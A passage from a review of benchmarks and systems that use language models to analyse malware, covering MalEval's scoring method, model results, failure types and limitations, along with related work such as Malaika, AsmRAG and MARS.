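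Each of seven language models analysed the apps as follows:

1. A program builds the call graph and finds the functions that the app can reach from its entry points, about 2,565 per app.
2. The language model summarises each function, using short descriptions of the functions that call it and those it calls. It also rates how sensitive the function is.
3. The same model receives up to 300 of its highest-rated summaries and writes a structured report.

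The limit of 300 is about 12% of an average app's reachable functions. If the model underrates a malicious function in the second step, the function may be left out of the report.

MalEval measures performance on its four analyst tasks as follows:

| Task | What a model has to do | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Function prioritisation | Base its evidence on the most sensitive code | Fall in evidence F1 after removing the top 10% of summaries |
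| Evidence attribution | List malicious operations and cite functions for them | Evidence F1, and whether the cited functions exist and support the claim |
| Behavioural synthesis | Combine the evidence into behaviours, such as privacy theft | Behaviour F1, and report quality as judged by language models |
| Sample discrimination | Decide whether the app is malware, and of which category | Benign apps dismissed, malware kept, category F1 |

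### Evidence triples

Free text is hard to compare, so every piece of evidence is written as a triple (action, asset, target). The action is what the malware does, the asset is what it acts on, and the target is the other party or component involved. A report that the flashlight app sends text messages to the attacker's server becomes (`SEND`, `SMS`, `C2_SERVER`), where C2 stands for "command and control". The models fill each triple from fixed lists of 16 actions, 20 assets and 13 targets. GPT-5 converted the expert reports into the same form.

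A program then compares each of the model's triples with those from the expert report:

```
S = 0.6 × (same action) + 0.3 × (same asset) + 0.1 × (same target)
match if S ≥ 0.8
```

Each bracket is 1 if the parts match and 0 if they don't. If the reference is (`SEND`, `SMS`, `C2_SERVER`), some possible answers score as follows:

| Model's triple | S | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| (`SEND`, `SMS`, `C2_SERVER`) | 1.0 | Yes |
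| (`SEND`, `SMS`, `AD_NETWORK`) | 0.9 | Yes |
| (`SEND`, `CONTACTS`, `C2_SERVER`) | 0.7 | No |
| (`STEAL`, `SMS`, `C2_SERVER`) | 0.4 | No |

A match requires both the action and the asset to agree. The target never changes the result, because the action and asset together score 0.9, which passes the 0.8 threshold, while either one with only the target falls short. Some closely related labels, such as `SMS` and `CALL_LOGS`, count as equal. Unless `STEAL` and `SEND` also count as equal, the last row is a miss, even though both triples could describe the same upload.

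Ignoring the target loses information an analyst needs. Premium-rate fraud and xunbaikew1's chain message to the user's contacts differ mainly in who receives the message. The list of targets has no entry for phone numbers, so both would probably become (`SEND`, `SMS`, `NULL`). The triple also has no place for a trigger, so it can't record that MoonSms sends messages at night.

### Accurate citations, incomplete evidence

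Here are the main results, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | Cited functions exist | Cited functions support the claim | Evidence F1 | Behaviour F1 | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 58% | 7% | 36% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 93% | 78% | 12% | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 83% | 20% | 55% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 87% | 27% | 61% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 69% | 19% | 55% | 8% |
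| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 92% | 24% | 67% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 87% | 30% | 60% | 33% |

Depending on the model, the cited functions supported the claim in 58% to 92% of cases, but evidence F1 was only 7% to 30%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models can interpret individual functions but are poor at combining findings across functions into correct evidence.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the two scores also measure different things. Support depends only on the claim and the code, whereas evidence F1 depends on what the expert wrote. Suppose an expert report yields eight triples, and a model lists ten that the code fully supports, of which three match the expert's:

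```
precision = 3/10
recall    = 3/8
F1        = 2 × 3 / (10 + 8) = 0.33
```

The other seven triples may be real operations that the expert didn't think worth mentioning. A low F1 can therefore result from invented evidence, missed evidence or a different choice of what to report.

The function prioritisation results suggest that the stronger models did use the code. Without the top 10% of its summaries, Claude's evidence F1 fell 12.3 points from 30%. Llama's fell only 1.4 points, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on prior assumptions. But Llama started at only 7%, so it still lost a fifth of its score.

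Category F1 looks worst of all. Three of the models scored below the 16% or so that random guessing among the six malware categories would achieve. Some of these errors are partly a matter of naming, because the models mostly mislabelled banking malware as "trojan", and security companies commonly call such malware "banking trojans". Other errors are clearer. For example, Claude and Gemini classified no rootkits correctly, and DeepSeek called a rootkit from the ZNIU family spyware although it had found the code that gains extra privileges.

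The models were better at recognising malware than at dismissing false alarms. They correctly identified 78% to 98% of the malware but only 36% to 88% of the benign apps. GPT-4o mini identified nearly 97% of the malware but just 9 of the 25 benign apps, so an analyst would learn little from its "malicious" verdict.

### Changing what the model receives

When Zheng and colleagues removed the descriptions of callers and callees, evidence F1 fell for all seven models. Claude's score fell from 30.0% to 22.5%, and DeepSeek's fell from 26.6% to 25.2%. A function that uploads a file looks much the same in a backup app and in spyware, and its caller may be the only sign of which kind of app it belongs to.

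Six of the seven models also cited more functions that didn't exist. DeepSeek's score for real citations fell from 90% to 75%, and Llama's from 69% to 53%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models invented plausible functions to fill the gaps.

When decompiled code replaced the summaries, only 28% of the selected functions fitted into DeepSeek's input, and its behaviour F1 fell from 61% to 54%. But the share of benign apps it dismissed rose from 60% to 96%. The researchers attribute this rise to the finer detail in the code. The summaries may also have made ordinary functions sound suspicious, a complaint one analyst made about GPT-4's explanations in Fujii and Yamagishi's study.

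Adding the app's name, version, components and signing details also reduced false alarms. Gemini dismissed 83% of the benign apps, up from 48%, and Claude dismissed all of them. But evidence F1 didn't generally improve, and removing the most sensitive functions had less effect than before. The models may have recognised familiar apps or developers, which would make their verdicts more accurate without improving their descriptions of the code.

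### How the reports failed

To see where the analysis went wrong, Zheng and colleagues read 350 reports, one by each model on each of 50 malicious apps. They sorted the failures into five types:

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong category despite good evidence | 35.6% | The model finds hidden downloads and remote control but calls a rootkit a trojan |
| Decisive evidence missing | 34.5% | The model reports encryption and a download but misses the theft of banking data |
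| Evidence not connected | 23.6% | The model finds stolen passwords and monitored notifications but not the financial fraud they serve |
| Evidence misread | 3.7% | The model takes a fake Instagram login page for an ordinary web app |
| Claim goes beyond the evidence | 2.6% | The model takes Android's standard task scheduler for a channel to an attacker |

These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all reports, but the two may be nearly the same. The only total up to 350 that gives these exact percentages is 348, so either almost every report failed in some way or some reports are counted more than once. Both are possible, since the paper assigns each failed report to one type but also notes that the types can overlap.

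Outright overstatement was rare, while missing and unconnected evidence made up 58% of the failures. An analyst could confirm every statement in such a report and still not learn what the malware was for.

### How good is the benchmark?

MalEval is a clear improvement on CAMA because human experts wrote the reports behind its reference. Several features still limit what its scores mean.

Each expert report covers 3.7 apps on average, because security companies usually write about a whole malware family. A model may therefore lose points for missing a behaviour that only other apps in the family have. Zheng and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding apps whose reports mixed several variants without clear labels, but two versions of the same malware can still differ.

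Some of the reference behaviour may also be absent from the code the models received. Forty-one of the 230 malicious apps are packed, and MalEval doesn't cover native code or code that an app loads while it runs. An expert could have found behaviour hidden in this code by unpacking the app or watching it run, and a model would then be penalised for omitting behaviour it had no way to find.

GPT-5's conversion of the expert reports is another possible source of error. Four security researchers checked the triples and behaviour labels and corrected 28 mistakes. They checked that each piece of evidence appeared in the report and had the right labels, but the listed checks don't include looking for anything GPT-5 had left out. If the evaluated model correctly reported something GPT-5 had omitted, its answer would look wrong.

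Three language models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, also judged whether the cited functions supported each claim and how good each report was. None was among the seven evaluated models, but they came from the same companies as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which were. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on both judged measures. This could reflect bias towards models from the same company, though Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest behaviour F1, which doesn't depend on the judges' scores.

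The judges largely agreed with one another, but judges trained on similar text can make the same mistake. A manual check is better evidence, and it found only 8 mismatches among 350 quality scores. However, Zheng and colleagues report no such check for the scores on whether functions support the claims, and the 58% to 92% range is based entirely on those scores.

With 25 benign apps, each app changes the result by four percentage points. DeepSeek's 60% is consistent with a true rate from about 41% to 77%, so most of the differences between models on false alarms could be due to chance.

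All seven models date from 2024 or 2025. Current models are several generations newer, so these scores are not an upper limit on what language models can do.

### Newer models and systems

Malaika comes from the same team as LAMD and MalEval and is designed to prevent the kinds of failure that MalEval found. One language model, the Explorer, examines a suspicious function and proposes a behaviour. It can request summaries of the function's callers or class for more context. Another model, the Reviewer, checks whether the code supports the proposal and sends it back if evidence is missing. The final report may include only findings the Reviewer has accepted.

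The Explorer can cite an ATT&CK technique only after it has observed a concrete behaviour and looked up a matching entry in the catalogue. This should stop a model from recognising a malware family and then citing techniques from memory.

On the full MalEval benchmark, Malaika produced better reports than earlier malware-analysis systems. It was also cheaper than the coding agents Codex and Claude Code and reached more precise conclusions. Qian and colleagues attribute much of this to how the system organises the work, and tests with parts of the system removed supported their view. However, the Reviewer is still a language model, so it may miss the same plausible errors as the Explorer.

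In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine frontier models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, in which an agent has to extract a hidden text from a program. Finding the text doesn't prove that the agent understood the program, because it may have remembered a published solution. The researchers therefore scored eight stages of the work separately. For the stages that require understanding, they used a language model as a judge, didn't tell it whether the agent had succeeded, and checked its scores against a human expert's.

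The choice of model mattered most, and prompting strategy had a smaller effect that varied by model. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Malaika adds tools and a review step rather than only changing the prompt. But larger, newer or more expensive models were not reliably better in the Reveree tests. Those tests used puzzles rather than malware, so it is unclear how much MalEval's scores would rise with current models.

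### Checking one claim at a time

A report can also be split into single claims and checked against the code, without an expert report. Karbab (2026) did this for *AsmRAG*, a Windows malware detector that compares each function in a file with a library of functions from known programs. If enough of the file's functions resemble known malware, AsmRAG flags the file and picks one representative function. A language model then explains what this function has in common with its closest match in the library.

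Karbab took explanations for 500 malicious files and split them into 2,148 claims. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, received each claim together with the assembly code of both functions. It had to cite specific instructions before deciding whether the code supported the claim:

| Type of claim | Number | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, such as a constant or a loop | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
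| Structural, such as a pattern of API calls | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behavioural, such as a role in an attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All, as published | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

The published totals don't quite match the rows above them, which imply 92.1%, 5.6% and 2.3%. The difference is too small to affect the main result that support falls as claims become more useful. Half the claims are about details like registers and constants. An analyst cares more about the code's role in an attack, and claims about that role were unsupported about 15 times as often.

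The judge seems fairly reliable for this task. Karbab ran it three times and took the majority answer. A reverse engineer with 11 years of experience then independently labelled 200 of the claims and disagreed with the judge on 19. Sixteen of these disagreements involved the "partly supported" category, and the other three were between supported and unsupported. Giving the judge the code probably helped, since it could look for an instruction instead of assessing how plausible a claim sounded.

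For 120 other explanations, Karbab had the programs' source code. An automated check tested whether each algorithm or constant named in the explanations appeared in that code, and 11 of 527 did not. Some of these names were too specific, such as "CRC-32" for a custom checksum. The check doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, but a claim passes if the name appears anywhere in the source file, even if the explained function does something else.

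Neither check tests the third condition, that the claims together establish the conclusion. In a published example, AsmRAG explains a function from the Ramnit malware. The function searches memory for a Windows library and finds the API functions it needs by comparing scrambled versions of their names. Every claim in the explanation was correct, but an analyst learns from it that the program hides its API calls, not what it does with them.

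The explanation also covers only one function, while AsmRAG's verdict depends on the share of the file's functions that resemble malware. Because all 500 files were malicious, the audit doesn't show how often the system would generate a false reason for flagging a harmless program.

### Claims with a score

MARS, which Choi (2026), in *MARS*, tested on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, uses claims to calculate the verdict itself. A language model receives evidence such as imports, strings and section details, and returns a list of claims. Each has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula multiplies the category's weight by a number that depends on the severity, then adds up the results. For example:

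| Claim | Severity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious API usage | 4 | 2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75 |
| May start automatically with the computer | 3 | 2.0 × 1.0 = 2.00 |
| Contains a web address | 3 | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 |
| Has a trusted signature | 2 | −1.5 × 0.75 = −1.125 |
| **Total** | | **4.625** |

The language models differ in how many claims they produce and how severely they rate them, so Choi set separate thresholds for each model. With a total of 4.625, the program would be labelled benign under the thresholds for Gemini 2.5 Flash, suspicious under those for GLM-5.2, and malicious under those for Qwen3.5.

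Anyone with the stored claims can repeat this calculation without running the language model again. Choi did so for 9,456 verdicts and got the same label every time, including for two models that their provider had since withdrawn. An analyst can also change a weight and see which verdicts would change, which isn't possible with a language model that outputs only "malicious".

An exact replay shows only that the arithmetic is the same. If the model wrongly claimed that the program starts automatically with the computer, that claim would add 2.00 to the total on every replay, and the verdict would be reproducible but possibly wrong. In MARS, a second run of the language model can mark each claim as supported or not, but in Choi's tests these marks didn't affect the score. They also came from the same model, which may repeat its mistake. Choi acknowledges that no experts checked whether the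 claims were true.

The claims can also change between runs. When Choi ran three models ten times on 59 programs, between 50% and 86% of the programs got the same label every time, depending on the model and the type of program. The share was between 63% and 93% when the models gave a verdict directly.

Direct verdicts were also more accurate for all six models in the main test, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from the formula, because Choi chose the category weights by hand. Adjusting the thresholds didn't close the gap.

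Accurate verdicts don't show that the claims behind them are true. On the Windows files, a simple classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 93.6% using only a program's processor type, size, randomness, packing and signature, without making any claims about behaviour. The language models' direct verdicts averaged 92.4%.
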